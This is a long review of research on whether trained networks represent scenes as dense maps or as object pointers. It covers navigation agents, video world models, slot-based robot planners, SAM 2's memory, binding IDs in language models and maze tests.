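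A second experiment tested whether that information is useful for navigation. Wijmans and colleagues trained a new agent to start with another agent's final memory, then sent it over the same route. Path efficiency rose from 62.9% to 85.0%, but only part of this gain came from the memory, because efficiency was only 13 points higher with copied memories than with blank ones. The copied memories helped just as much on the way back from the goal to the start, and the new agent took shortcuts through places the first one had never visited, which a stored sequence of moves would not explain.

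The memory is also selective. Other decoders, used to reconstruct where an agent had been, made larger errors on detours that looped back on themselves. A dense map of everything explored would have kept these detours, since they cross free space. The memory seems closer to an outline of the useful route and its surroundings. No experiment edited one part of the memory, for example to block a doorway, so it is unclear whether a small edit would change one location or the whole route.

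The sensor also gave the agents exact coordinates in a single frame of reference, which they could use to relate any two places they had visited. Training only had to produce the record of obstacles and passages within that frame. Wijmans and colleagues found no conclusive evidence of a floor plan in the memories of agents that also had a depth camera, and they suspect that sight allowed simpler solutions.

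### A layout from unordered memories

*Building Spatial World Models from Sparse Transitional Episodic Memories* (He, Daigle and Bashivan, 2026) also removes the coordinates. Its Episodic Spatial World Model receives an unordered set of memories, each describing a single step with a starting place, an action and the place it leads to. The model has to fill in the missing part of a step that isn't in the set, such as the action that leads from one place to another.

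Most experiments used small rooms made of hexagonal cells, with six possible directions of movement from each cell. If moving east from A leads to B and moving northeast from A leads to C, then C must lie northwest of B, even though no memory connects them. The model has to combine more steps to relate places that are further apart in the set of memories. Each set contained the minimum number of steps needed to connect all the places, which is 18 for an open room with 19 places.

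He and colleagues shuffled the names of the places for every training example, so the model couldn't store any particular room in its weights. It had to work out each layout from the memories and hold it in its activations. A transformer learned to do this well, while two networks that read the memories one at a time struggled to beat chance in open rooms with unfamiliar place names. The architecture mattered even without a grid, probably because attention can look up a memory by its content.

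He and colleagues plotted the activations using ISOMAP, a method that reduces high-dimensional points to two or three dimensions while trying to preserve distances along the surface on which they lie. The plots resembled the rooms, with open rooms appearing as smooth, slightly curved sheets and walls as breaks in them. Path lengths through the activations closely matched path lengths through the room, with an R² of 0.89. On another measure of how well the two sets of distances agree, the trained model scored 0.78 and an untrained one 0.50, so part of the resemblance was there before training.

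This geometry reflects free space, because two places on opposite sides of a wall end up far apart. But it shows only that places a short walk apart have similar activations, not that each place has its own entry. There is some evidence that the model has no finished map. Every question concerned a single step, yet the model's answers were less certain when it had to link more memories. With a complete map, neighbouring places should be about equally easy to relate, however many memories had gone into placing them. The model may instead work out the relevant part of the layout for each question.

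An ordinary search program does the navigating, using the model to predict where each action would lead. It follows the predicted steps until it finds the goal, then carries out the route. This succeeded in 96.8% of attempts, and the routes were almost as short as possible. The search therefore gets its information about free space from the model's predictions. A variant of the program also used distances between activations to decide which actions to try first. This shows that the geometry can guide a search, but not that the model uses it to make predictions.

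When the room changed, the agent edited its memories instead of its activations. If a predicted step failed, it deleted the memories that no longer fitted, explored to replace them and planned again. It reached the goal 93% of the time after new obstacles appeared. A second agent, which had learned to navigate in the same rooms with its own store of memories, did so 72% of the time. The designers chose to store the room as a list of connections, which are as easy to edit as links on a topological map.

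The second agent's activations also never came to resemble the room, and researchers failed to find floor plans in the memories of sighted agents. These results suggest that learning to reach goals doesn't reliably produce a map. An agent only needs enough information to choose its next move, whereas a model that has to answer questions about any step in the room has more use for the whole layout.

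## World models that predict video, with and without object slots

A network that predicts the next frame of a video has to predict the whole picture, so a complete layout is more useful to it than to a navigating agent. Some of these world models store a vector for each region of the frame, so they have a grid by design. Others store a few vectors called slots, and training is meant to make each slot represent one object.

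### Two simulators of Atari games

IRIS and DIAMOND, which have no object slots, learn to simulate Atari games so that an agent can practise in the simulation. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed versions of both trained on Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and on Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth.

IRIS compresses each 64 × 64 pixel frame into a 4 × 4 grid of tokens. Each token is one of 512 entries in a learned codebook, so a frame is encoded in 16 × 9 = 144 bits. A ten-layer transformer predicts the tokens of the next frame. *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (2022), which introduced IRIS, says it is key that the compression preserves things like a ball, a player or an enemy.

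DIAMOND is a diffusion network, so it generates a frame by starting from noise and removing it in a few steps. Its early stages shrink the picture to a small grid, called the bottleneck, and its late stages enlarge the grid again. Skip connections carry detail past the bottleneck from the early stages to the late ones.

Zhang took the true positions of the ball and paddle from the game's memory and trained linear probes on 10,000 frames per game. For Breakout, the best layers gave these values of R²:

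| Input to the linear probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Untrained network | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |

In Pong, the probes read the ball's position with an R² of 0.97 in IRIS and 0.98 in DIAMOND. Zhang attributes the higher scores to Pong's simpler picture, which has no bricks.

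By Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's criteria, the results for the paddle and the score are not evidence of a learned world model, because an equally simple probe reads both from the raw pixels. The ball is better evidence, because the pixel probe's R² for it was negative, meaning the probe did worse than always guessing the average. The ball is visible in the frame, so the pixels do contain its position, but it covers very few of the thousands of pixels, and 10,000 frames may have been too few to learn a reliable weight for each one. The comparison shows that the networks put the ball's position into a form that is easier to read.

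In IRIS, probes could already read the ball's horizontal position from the network that compresses the frames before the transformer, with an R² of 0.83, and the transformer added only 0.02. Zhang suggests that the compression handles space while the transformer handles change over time, but probes of single frames can't test this. In DIAMOND, linear probes read the ball's position best at the bottleneck. In one of the late stages, a linear probe scored −0.27 and a nonlinear probe 0.91, so the position was still encoded there, but not linearly.

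These scores are consistent with both formats, since a linear probe can read a coordinate from a dense map as easily as from a list of objects. Edits could distinguish the two formats, and Zhang tried two kinds.

In the first, Zhang shifted the activations in IRIS's sixth layer along each probe's direction and measured how much the predicted probabilities for the next tokens changed, using the KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ). Larger shifts changed the predictions more, with a correlation of about 0.97, and Zhang concludes that the network uses these directions. But larger shifts in almost any direction should change the output more, and the paper reports no comparison with random directions. The KL divergence also doesn't show whether the ball moved. A convincing test would generate the next frame after the edit and check that the ball had moved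 while the paddle and bricks stayed in place.

The strongest pushes also had about 16 times more effect along the paddle's direction than along the ball's. Zhang takes this to mean IRIS relies more on the paddle. But the paddle is bigger than the ball, so moving it would change more of the picture.

In the second experiment, Zhang replaced each of the 16 tokens in turn with zeros, an average token or a random codebook entry. The tokens' order of importance was nearly the same for all three replacements. The most important token in Breakout was at the top left, which Zhang describes as the region of the score and bricks. Replacing it changed about half of the predicted tokens.

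Zhang's conclusion that tokens containing objects matter most is harder to accept. A token's effect correlated with its distance from the ball at about 0.56 in Breakout and 0.13 in Pong. Taken literally, this means that tokens further from the ball mattered more. Each token also covers a sixteenth of the screen and can include the ball, several bricks and some empty space, so replacing one can't show whether the network uses the empty space.

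Breakout's wall of bricks would make a good test of object count, because a short list of pointers couldn't cover every brick. Zhang probed the score but not the individual bricks. *Diffusion for World Modeling* (2024), which introduced DIAMOND, compares frames that DIAMOND and IRIS generated after training on the same data. The bricks and score were inconsistent from one frame to the next in IRIS's version of Breakout, but not in DIAMOND's. A probe can read the score almost perfectly from IRIS's activations on real frames, even though IRIS fails to keep the score steady in the frames it generates. IRIS's 144 bits may be too few to encode the whole wall.

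### How slots compete for patches

Designers can also build a list of objects into the network. The usual method is Slot Attention, which Francesco Locatello and colleagues introduced in 2020. It makes the slots compete for each image patch. The attention weights for a patch add up to 1 across all the slots, so a larger weight for one slot leaves less for the others. Ordinary attention has no such competition, because each query's weights add up to 1 across the tokens and two queries can both put all their weight on the same token.

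Spieler, Villar-Corrales and Behnke (2026), in *Slot-MPC*, set out the procedure for video. Each slot produces a query q and each patch produces a key k and a value v. The share of patch l that goes to slot n is

A(n, l) = exp(q_n · k_l / √D) / Σ_m exp(q_m · k_l / √D),

where m runs over all the slots and D is the length of a slot. Each slot then takes a weighted average of the patches it has won:

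u_n = Σ_l A(n, l) v_l / Σ_l A(n, l).

A recurrent unit, a small network that controls how much of the slot's old content is kept, combines that content with u_n. The whole procedure then repeats with the same weights, usually two or three times per frame.

Suppose there are two slots and three patches, where patches 1 and 2 show a red block and patch 3 shows a blue ball. The first slot's match scores with the three patches are 2, 2 and 0, and the second slot's are 0, 0 and 2. The softmax gives the first slot 88% of each red patch and 12% of the blue one, and the second slot gets the rest. The first slot's average is therefore 47% patch 1, 47% patch 2 and 6% patch 3, while 79% of the second slot's average comes from patch 3. After the update, the first slot looks more like the red block, so it will probably get a larger share of the red patches in the next round.

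Training pushes each slot to correspond to an object by requiring the network to rebuild the image from its slots, since competition alone isn't enough. A decoder turns each slot separately into a picture and a mask, and the masks determine how the pictures combine into one frame. A slot contains few numbers, so it can probably rebuild one coherent thing better than parts of several. Some newer versions rebuild the features of a pretrained vision network instead of the pixels, which works better on realistic video.

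A slot contains an object's features, whereas a pointer in the strict sense only gives access to them. A slot's attention weights are more like pointers, since they connect the slot to certain patches. But each patch's weight is divided among the slots, so some slot has to cover even a bare wall, which would get no index in Pylyshyn's theory.

A network with slots may also fail to find the objects. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) compared two slot encoders on the block-pushing task PushT. SlotContrast gave the agent and the block a slot each. VideoSAUR divided the picture into adjoining regions, so parts of one object fell into different slots and mixed with the background. These slots are closer to the cells of a very coarse map than to pointers to objects. They also fail the distance test, because two ends of the same block may be in different slots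 if they are far enough apart.

### Predicting one object at a time

A slot-based world model predicts the next contents of each slot instead of the next value of each patch. Nazirjonov and colleagues trace the approach back to C-SWM (2020), which paired an encoder for separate entities with a network that modeled the relations between them. SlotFormer (2023) replaced the relational network with a transformer that used slots as its tokens. More recent models also take actions as input, so a robot can use them to plan.

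Spieler and colleagues' model, Slot-MPC, is one of these. It encodes a camera image into four slots of 128 numbers, adds a vector for the robot's action to every slot, and predicts the next set:

Ŝ(t+1) = F(S(1), a(1), …, S(t), a(t)).

The model then uses the predicted slots as input for the next step. Attention between the slots lets it predict how one object affects another, as when a gripper pushes a cube. To plan, the robot encodes a picture of the goal into slots and looks for actions that minimise the squared distance between the predicted and goal slots. It carries out the first action, takes a new image and plans again.

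This comparison only makes sense if slot 2 holds the same object in both sets. Spieler and colleagues don't assume that it does, so they use Hungarian matching, an algorithm that finds the pairing of slots with the smallest total distance. Robots face the same data association problem with landmarks. Matching alone can't track identical objects that cross, because the algorithm would pair each one with whichever slot is most similar, wherever it came from.

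SlotContrast is designed to prevent the problem during training. Each frame's slots start from the previous frame's slots, and an added training objective rewards a slot for staying similar to itself from frame to frame and different from the others. Nazirjonov and colleagues found the order stable enough to compare the slots one to one without matching. A pointer should show this stability in the test of identity in motion. But the objects in their scenes look different from each other, so a slot could follow the block by its appearance.

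Models with object slots should pass the single-entry edit test almost automatically. The decoder draws each slot separately, so replacing one slot changes one object's picture and affects the others only where the masks overlap. Because the designers built in this separation, we would learn little about what training produced from seeing a model pass.

### Slots compared with patches

The main alternative, DINO-WM, keeps a dense map. It uses DINOv2, a pretrained vision network that it leaves unchanged, to encode each image as one vector per patch, and it learns to predict the next vector for every patch. In Spieler and colleagues' experiments, DINO-WM used 196 patches of 384 numbers each, or 75,264 in total, while Slot-MPC's four slots contain 512 in total.

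Spieler and colleagues tested both on four simulated robot tasks, with 50 attempts at each. They also removed parts of Slot-MPC to find out which ones mattered:

| Model | Press a button | Pull a lever | Stack cubes | Fit a square nut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot-MPC | 64% | 52% | 42% | 22% |
| Slot-MPC without slots | 62% | 48% | 20% | 4% |
| Slot-MPC without planning | 64% | 52% | 36% | 18% |
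| Slot-MPC with a sampling planner | 4% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| DINO-WM | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most of Slot-MPC's large lead over DINO-WM, shown in the first and last rows, comes from differences other than slots. Slot-MPC starts with a draft plan from a policy trained to imitate expert demonstrations, then improves the plan by following gradients through the world model. DINO-WM has no such policy and samples many random plans instead. When Slot-MPC also had to plan by sampling, it failed nearly as often as DINO-WM, even with the policy's help. The policy alone, without any planning, did as well as the full system on the first two tasks.

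The second row is a fairer comparison. Removing the slots made almost no difference for the button and the lever, but it reduced successes from 21 to 10 out of 50 at stacking and from 11 to 2 at the hardest task. These samples are small, but they suggest that slots help most when a task requires arranging several objects correctly.

Slots also made planning faster. On the button and lever tasks, a single planning step took 0.42 seconds with Slot-MPC and 144 seconds with DINO-WM. Planning with gradients accounts for about a factor of ten of this difference, since Slot-MPC took 4.2 seconds with its sampling planner.

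The quality of the predictions is harder to compare. Spieler and colleagues report that DINO-WM's predicted images looked plausible but no longer matched the effects of the robot's actions over long horizons. They suspect that a model of the whole scene must be trained on many more combinations of states and actions than a model of separate objects.

Dense maps and slots also give different measures of the distance to a goal. DINO-WM averages the error over all patches. If a cube covers 4 of 196 patches, putting it in the wrong place affects only a few of the terms, while an error in its slot affects one term in four. Spieler and colleagues saw a similar effect when they had Slot-MPC compare the slots' masks, which cover pixels, instead of the slots themselves. Success at stacking fell from 42% to 30%, and at the hardest task from 22% to 10%. They say this is because masks favour the background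 and large objects.

Nazirjonov and colleagues ran a more closely matched comparison, in which every model used the same sampling planner and amount of computation. Their slot model succeeded at PushT in 84.7% of attempts with SlotContrast and 74.7% with VideoSAUR. They also trained the model with slots from different stages of SlotContrast's training. Success rose as the slots separated objects more cleanly (correlation 0.96), then levelled off once the separation was good. This is consistent with the slots helping because they correspond to objects, but the later stages had also had more training, which could have improved the slots in other ways.

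An earlier model had reached 85.3% with the weaker VideoSAUR slots by taking the robot's position as an extra input and learning to predict hidden slots from the visible ones during training. Neither addition helped much with the better slots. Without the position input, hiding one slot during training cut success from 84.7% to 72.0%, and hiding two cut it to 34.0%. The weaker slots had evidently left out information about the robot that the position input supplied.

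Nazirjonov and colleagues tested generalisation by changing the colours, sizes and shapes of objects after training. The slot model held up best, with DINO-WM close behind. LeWM, which compresses the whole image into one vector and learns its vision network from scratch, did much worse. In a second environment, where a robot arm moves a cube, a new background colour or camera angle lowered LeWM's score to near the 48% that random actions achieve. Every model failed when an object's shape changed, since shape also affects how the object moves when pushed.

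The pretrained vision network therefore seems to matter more for this kind of robustness than the choice between slots and patches. Even the small advantage of slots is uncertain, because the slot model used DINOv3 while DINO-WM used the older DINOv2.

The comparison leaves open whether slots generalise better to new numbers of objects, which is one of the main arguments for them. Nazirjonov and colleagues leave scenes with more objects to future work. One of their changes to PushT added a distracting object, but they gave the model four slots for PushT and three for the other environment, about as many as the scenes needed. With many more objects, some would have to share a slot. DINO-WM would still have 196 patches, and would have trouble only if the objects became too crowded for that many patches.

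The sparse codes in *LpWM* don't separate objects. Like LeWM, the model computes a single vector for the whole image, and training sets many of its entries to exactly zero. An active entry need not stand for an object. In the extreme case of the theory behind the model, the code has one entry for every possible state of the scene, and only one is active at a time. An object on a 12 by 12 grid then needs 144 entries, one for each position. Two distinct objects that may share a cell need 144 × 144 = 20,736, because each entry stands for the positions of both objects.

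### Memories of places that the model may not use

When a camera turns away from a table and back again, a video model needs some memory of what was on the table to predict the view. Engineers often add a store of past frames or features, labelled by camera position, which resembles a map of places. Better predictions with this store do not necessarily mean that the model remembers the layout.

Tiwari, Bhalla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Video Memory Use What It Retrieves?*, tested this by swapping memories. They attached such a store to DINO-WM and trained only the part that reads and writes it. When the camera returned to an earlier place, they let the model look up the correct memory but replaced its contents before the model used them. They measured recovery much as in patching, from 0% for the model's performance without memory to 100% for its performance with the correct memory.

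On videos of people doing everyday activities, a memory from a different scene recovered 93% of the benefit. An average of all the memories from training recovered all of it, although it contained nothing about the place shown. Random vectors recovered almost nothing. The store therefore seems to have improved predictions in some general way rather than by supplying the layout. On another dataset, the average memory recovered only 70%, so the model may have used some specific information there, but this estimate is based on only two recordings.

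WorldMem, which generates Minecraft video, was trained with its memory from the beginning. A memory of the wrong place from the same journey provided 94.1% of the benefit of the correct memory, and one from a different journey in a different landscape provided 43.7%. The model apparently uses its memory more for what the surroundings look like than for what was at a particular spot.

These swaps show that a store indexed by place can improve a model's output without serving as a map. They concern memory across frames, so they don't show that the models lack a layout of the current frame. DINO-WM, for example, has a vector for every patch whether or not its memory works.

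### SAM 2's maps and object pointers

The same test gave a very different result for SAM 2, a model from Meta that follows objects through video. A user clicks on an object in one frame, and the model outlines it in the others (Ravi, Gabeur and colleagues, 2024, *SAM 2*). SAM 2 does not predict future frames, but it is useful here because its memory explicitly contains both maps and vectors called object pointers.

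After SAM 2 outlines the object in a frame, it combines the outline with the image features and stores the result as a grid. It also stores an object pointer, which comes from the part of the network that draws the outline. There, a special token gathers information from the image and the user's click, and the token's final activation determines the outline. *Beyond the Encoder* (2026) explains that a learned function converts this activation into a pointer of 256 numbers.

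According to *3AM* (2026), SAM 2's memory holds grids for the frame with the click and up to six recent frames, along with up to 16 pointers. For an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, each grid has 64 by 64 cells, so a full set of seven provides 28,672 tokens. SAM 2 splits each pointer into four tokens of the same length as the grid tokens, so 16 pointers provide 64. Patches of each new frame attend to both kinds of token before the model draws the next outline.

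The pointers have little in common with Pylyshyn's indexes apart from the name. All 16 belong to the same object, one for each of 16 frames, and none follows it from frame to frame. They also describe the object rather than point to it. Ravi and colleagues say they carry high-level information about what the object is. The grids record where the object was, and the model gives the pointers no spatial position code because they don't correspond to any particular place.

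Tiwari and colleagues replaced the grids, the pointers or both with those of an object from another video. They scored the outlines from 0 to 1 for how well the region and its boundary matched the correct ones. The first test used ten DAVIS videos in which the object was mostly in view. The second used 100 cases from MOSEv2 in which an object disappeared for at least five frames, and scored the outline when the object returned.

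| Memory | DAVIS, object in view | MOSEv2, object returning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.926 | 0.459 |
| Wrong grids | 0.182 | 0.000 |
| Wrong pointers | 0.927 | 0.385 |
| Both wrong | 0.183 | 0.000 |
| All zeros | 0.173 | 0.036 |

SAM 2 depends almost entirely on the grids while the object is in view, but the pointers start to matter when the object returns after an absence. In the 49 cases where the model found the returning object with its memory intact, giving it the wrong pointers reduced the score from 0.910 to 0.757. This makes sense if the pointers record what the object looks like, since its last known position is less useful after an absence.

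Ravi and colleagues' own ablation also supports this. The pointers didn't improve average accuracy across nine datasets that were new to the model, but they clearly helped on the validation videos from the team's own dataset and on LVOSv2, a benchmark of long videos.

Tracking also depends on which pointers the model reads. SAM 2 uses the pointer from the clicked frame and those from the 15 most recent frames. Its successor, SAM 3, skips recent frames whose outlines it rated as poor. *SAM3RL* (2026) trains a policy to decide which frames stay in memory, and fills the remaining places with pointers from frames that the policy has recently dropped. After the first 200 rounds of training, this method tracked objects better than either of the older rules. The experiment changed only the choice of pointers, so SAM 3's pointers affect its tracking too, but it doesn't show how much worse SAM 3 would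 track without them.

The swaps are good evidence that SAM 2 relies on maps, but each map is a grid containing the outline of a single object rather than a whole scene. SAM 2 keeps a separate memory for every object it follows, so it has no fixed limit on the number of objects, though each one adds computation. Because the swaps replaced whole grids, they can't show whether the cells for empty background matter.

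Ravi and colleagues report that SAM 2 can confuse nearby objects that look alike, such as identical juggling balls. They had tried to prevent this by sometimes training it to follow an object in one of four copies of a video shown side by side. They suggest that modeling motion more explicitly would help. Keeping a separate memory for each ball evidently isn't enough if the model can't match each ball in a new frame to the right memory.

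*SAM 3* (2025) describes a version called Multiplex that comes closer to combining a feature map with a few pointers. All the objects share one spatial memory, and each has its own embedding, a vector the network uses to identify which of the shared features belong to that object. If these embeddings work as pointers, swapping the embeddings of two objects should swap their outlines without changing the rest of the picture.

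## Language models that read about a scene

A text description of a scene is closer to a list of objects than to a map, even before a language model processes it. The sentence "the cup is on the table" has a word for each object and none for the empty parts of the room. A video model, by contrast, has to determine which patches belong to the same object.

A language model that reads about a scene has to track which facts belong to which object, a problem known as binding. If a text puts a coin in box A and a key in box B, the model has to record which item is in which box, not just that the text mentioned all four, to say what is in box A.

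### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that the language model LLaMA-30b marks both members of a pair with a matching tag, which they call a binding ID. The network adds the tag to the activation as a vector. For the k-th pair in the text,

entity activation = f_E(e) + b_E(k), attribute activation = f_A(a) + b_A(k),

where f_E(e) and f_A(a) represent the content ("box A", "coin") and the binding vectors b_E(k) and b_A(k) depend only on the number of the pair. To answer a question about box A, the network looks for the attribute whose ID matches that of box A.

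If this is correct, exchanging the IDs of the coin and the key should exchange the answers, even though every word in the text stays the same:

| Word | ID before the swap | ID after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Box A | 1 | 1 |
| Coin | 1 | 2 |
| Box B | 2 | 2 |
| Key | 2 | 1 |

Box A now has the same ID as the key. Swapping the two boxes' IDs as well would restore the original answers, because box A and the coin would then both have ID 2.

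Feng and Steinhardt ran this experiment on texts about where two people live. A text might place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and the network had to name each person's city. To find the vector to add, they subtracted the first country's activation from the second's and averaged the result over 500 samples. The countries' own contributions cancel out in the average, which leaves b_A(2) − b_A(1). Adding this difference to the first country's activation and subtracting it from the second's swaps their IDs. They found the vector for people in the same way.

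| Edit | Correct about the first person | Correct about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' IDs | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the people's IDs | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| The same three edits with random vectors | 97–98% | 100% |

An answer counts as correct if it matches the original text, so a score near zero shows that the network gave the other person's city. The random vectors were as long as the real ones, which rules out the possibility that any large enough disturbance would reverse the answers.

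The ID is not just the word's position in the text. When Feng and Steinhardt altered the position encoding so that the two countries appeared to have swapped places, the answers hardly changed. The network also used IDs when a text listed both people first and both countries afterwards, so it doesn't just pair up words from the same sentence. Binding vectors from other tasks worked too. In texts with three people, vectors from a task about favourite foods gave 80% accuracy, compared with 88% for the task's own vectors and about 30% for random ones.

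A binding ID fits the definition of an object pointer because it picks out one pair and contains nothing about what the pair is. It also does well on the single-entry edit. Changing the binding ID moves the whole coin to the other box, while the coin's features stay in the activation for "coin".

However, binding IDs are not perfectly distinct. When Feng and Steinhardt tried many combinations of binding vectors, the network confused pairs whose vectors were close together, with accuracy near the 50% expected from guessing. Models also don't use binding IDs for every task. In a multiple-choice task, a related model stored each answer's letter directly in the activations for the answer's text, with no abstract ID connecting the two.

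### Following a pointer in two steps

The swap experiment shows that the IDs matter, but it doesn't show how the network looks up an answer. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces the lookup through Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The model reads short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, then answers a question about what one character believes a container holds.

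In a process called a lookback, the network makes two copies of a reference, such as "first character". One copy, the address, sits beside the information the network may need later (the payload). The other, the pointer, goes to the end of the question. The pointer forms an attention query and the address forms a key. When they match, attention brings the payload to the end of the question.

The references are ordering IDs, which mark whether a character, container or drink came first or second in the story. In the first of two lookbacks, the network matches the IDs of the character and container in the question and retrieves the ID of the drink, for example "second drink". In the second, it follows that ID to retrieve the word "coffee".

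To separate these steps, Prakash and colleagues copied the activation at the end of a second story's prompt into the network's run on the first story. The first story mentioned beer and then coffee, and the correct answer was coffee. The second story reversed the order of the characters and containers and used new drinks, and its correct answer was tea, the first drink. When they copied the activation after layer 56, the network answered "tea". When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the network answered "beer", which was wrong for both stories. The copied activation must have represented "first drink", which the network then looked up in the story it was reading.

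This result is some of the clearest evidence for pointers in a trained network, because an activation that already contained the drink could not have produced "beer". But the stories had only two characters and two containers, so each ID only had to distinguish first from second. Prakash and colleagues also ran the patches on 80 stories that the model had answered correctly, so they did not examine lookbacks in cases where the model fails.

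### Longer lists

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 groups and found that position alone no longer explained the answers. They distinguish three ways to retrieve an item. Suppose the original text says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. In a second text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. The researchers copy the activation at the end of the second question into the run on the first text, just before the network retrieves its answer:

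| Mechanism | What the copied activation contains | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "Second group" | Jam |
| Lexical | "Ann" | Ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to the word "pie" | Pie |

In Gemma-2-2b-it, the positional mechanism controlled the answer when the copied index referred to the first or last of 20 groups. For groups in the middle of the list, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers. Many of the other answers came from groups close to the one the index referred to, so the index still carried some positional information but was too imprecise to pick out a single group.

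The lexical and reflexive mechanisms fill in for it, depending on word order. Attention in these models only draws on earlier words, so in "Tim loves tea", the activation for "tea" can include information about Tim, but the activation for "Tim" can't include anything about tea. The network can therefore answer "What does Tim love?" with the lexical mechanism, by searching for the activation that contains Tim. To answer "Who loves tea?", it uses the reflexive mechanism, which retrieves a pointer to "Tim" and follows it to the word.

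A copied pointer to "pie" and a copied answer "pie" would give the same result in this experiment, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues repeated it with an answer, "cod", that did not appear in the original text. The network did not answer "cod", which one would expect if the copied activation held a pointer with nothing to point to. When they copied the activation one layer later, after the network had retrieved the word, it answered "cod".

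They also combined the mechanisms in a formula. The score of group i is

Y_i = w_pos N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex [i = i_L] + w_ref [i = i_R],

where i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the three mechanisms indicate. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, whose width σ depends on the place in the list, and each bracket equals 1 if its statement is true and 0 otherwise. The weights for the lexical and reflexive terms also vary with the group. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the formula matched the network's distribution of answers with a score of 0.95. A model that put all its weight on group i_P scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating all groups as equally likely.

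That comparison makes position look weaker than it is. A bell curve at i_P without the other two terms scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which word in the group the question asked for. Much of the simple model's failure came from treating the index as sharp. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same general pattern in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

As the number of objects grows, the model's pointers seem to interfere with each other rather than run out. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms that take over from the positional one are also further from Pylyshyn's idea of an index. The lexical mechanism finds an item by a description ("the one with Ann"), which indexes were supposed to make unnecessary. The reflexive pointer must encode something about its word, because when researchers copied it from a text with "pie" in the second group into one with "pie" in the third,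 it still pointed to "pie". The positional index is therefore the only one without content, and it becomes unreliable in the middle of a long list.

When Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences between the groups, up to 10,000 tokens in total, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional index almost vanished in the first half of the list, except for the first group. Two objects that are side by side in a room can be pages apart in its description, so this effect depends on where objects appear in the text rather than where they are in the room.

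### Directions for "above" and "left"

Binding IDs can record that the coin is in box A without recording where box A is. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) examines whether language models also represent the space that a text describes. It defines a spatial world model as a set of objects at discrete locations in three-dimensional space. Such a world model is linear if the language model's activations have a direction for each axis and each object's position is a combination of those directions.

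The study used short prompts with 61 objects and six spatial relations. In one example, a cup is above a table and a book is to the left of the cup. With the table at (0, 0, 0) and one unit for each relation, the cup would be at (0, 0, 1) and the book at (−1, 0, 1). The prompt doesn't directly relate the book to the table, but subtracting their coordinates shows that the book is above the table and to its left.

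To find the axes, the study trained linear probes to identify the relation word from the last token's activation. In a consistent space, the directions for "above" and "below" should be roughly opposite, and both should be at right angles to those for "left" and "right". The study then extracted a low-dimensional subspace from the relation directions using principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which a set of vectors varies most.

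The study also edited activations to test whether the model uses this representation. But even if directions affect the answers, they may not form one space shared by all the objects. A probe that identifies the word "above" detects a relation between two objects, and opposite words could have opposite directions just because of their meanings.

Editing one object's position could show whether a model places objects in a shared space or attaches a separate label to each object word. If researchers moved the cup two units to the right, a model with a shared space should output a new relation between the cup and the table. It should also either move the book, whose position the text gives only relative to the cup, or change the relation between the book and the cup. If each object word just carries a label such as "above the table", the edit should change only that label. Evidence of a shared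 space would still not establish a dense map, because the model could store a list of objects with coordinates, which is a mixed form.

*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports only weak spatial codes. Its linear probes for the variables needed in relational reasoning and in following spatial instructions reached an R² of at most 0.37 to 0.40, which leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. The study describes the representations as fragmented and contributing little to the model's decisions. A linear probe can also score low because the researchers chose the wrong variables, as happened at first with Othello-GPT.

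### Mazes written as text

A model that builds a layout from what it reads should solve a maze about equally well however the text describes it. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, gave four general-purpose language models mazes in two formats. One listed the connections between neighbouring cells, like the input to the small transformers trained only on mazes. The other drew the maze in rows of characters, with "#" for a wall and "." for an open square. For each size from 5 by 5 to 9 by 9 they used 50 mazes, and they counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference path exactly. These are the results when the prompt told the models to reason step by step:

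| Model | 5 × 5, list | 5 × 5, drawing | 7 × 7, list | 7 × 7, drawing | 9 × 9, list | 9 × 9, drawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86% | 34% | 80% | 16% | 42% | 14% |
| GPT-5-mini | 30% | 32% | 24% | 16% | 8% | 12% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 78% | 26% | 60% | 8% | 24% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 74% | 30% | 40% | 14% | 24% | 10% |

Three of the four models did far better with the list than with the drawing, though the drawing is already a map. One reason may be that a language model receives the drawing row by row, so a square and the one directly below it are a whole row of tokens apart, while the list gives every connection explicitly. The fourth model, GPT-5-mini, had similar and mostly low scores in both formats.

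Li and colleagues conclude that the models have no robust spatial world model and rely on methods tied to a particular format. They also note that their evidence is behavioural, so a model could store the layout and fail to use it. The scores for drawings were also strangely uniform across models and prompts. Gemini-2.5-Flash got 16% of the 7 by 7 drawings right with each of three different prompts. Some feature of the drawings or the scoring may have lowered every model's scores, in which case part of the gap has nothing to do with how the models represent space.

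With the lists, the instruction to reason raised Gemini-2.5-Flash's score on 5 by 5 mazes from 8% to 86% and Claude-Haiku-4.5's from 0% to 78%. Apparently the models can't compute the whole route internally before they start to answer, and they use their written steps as a working record. That reduces the need for an internal map, because the model can consult the description in the prompt at every step.

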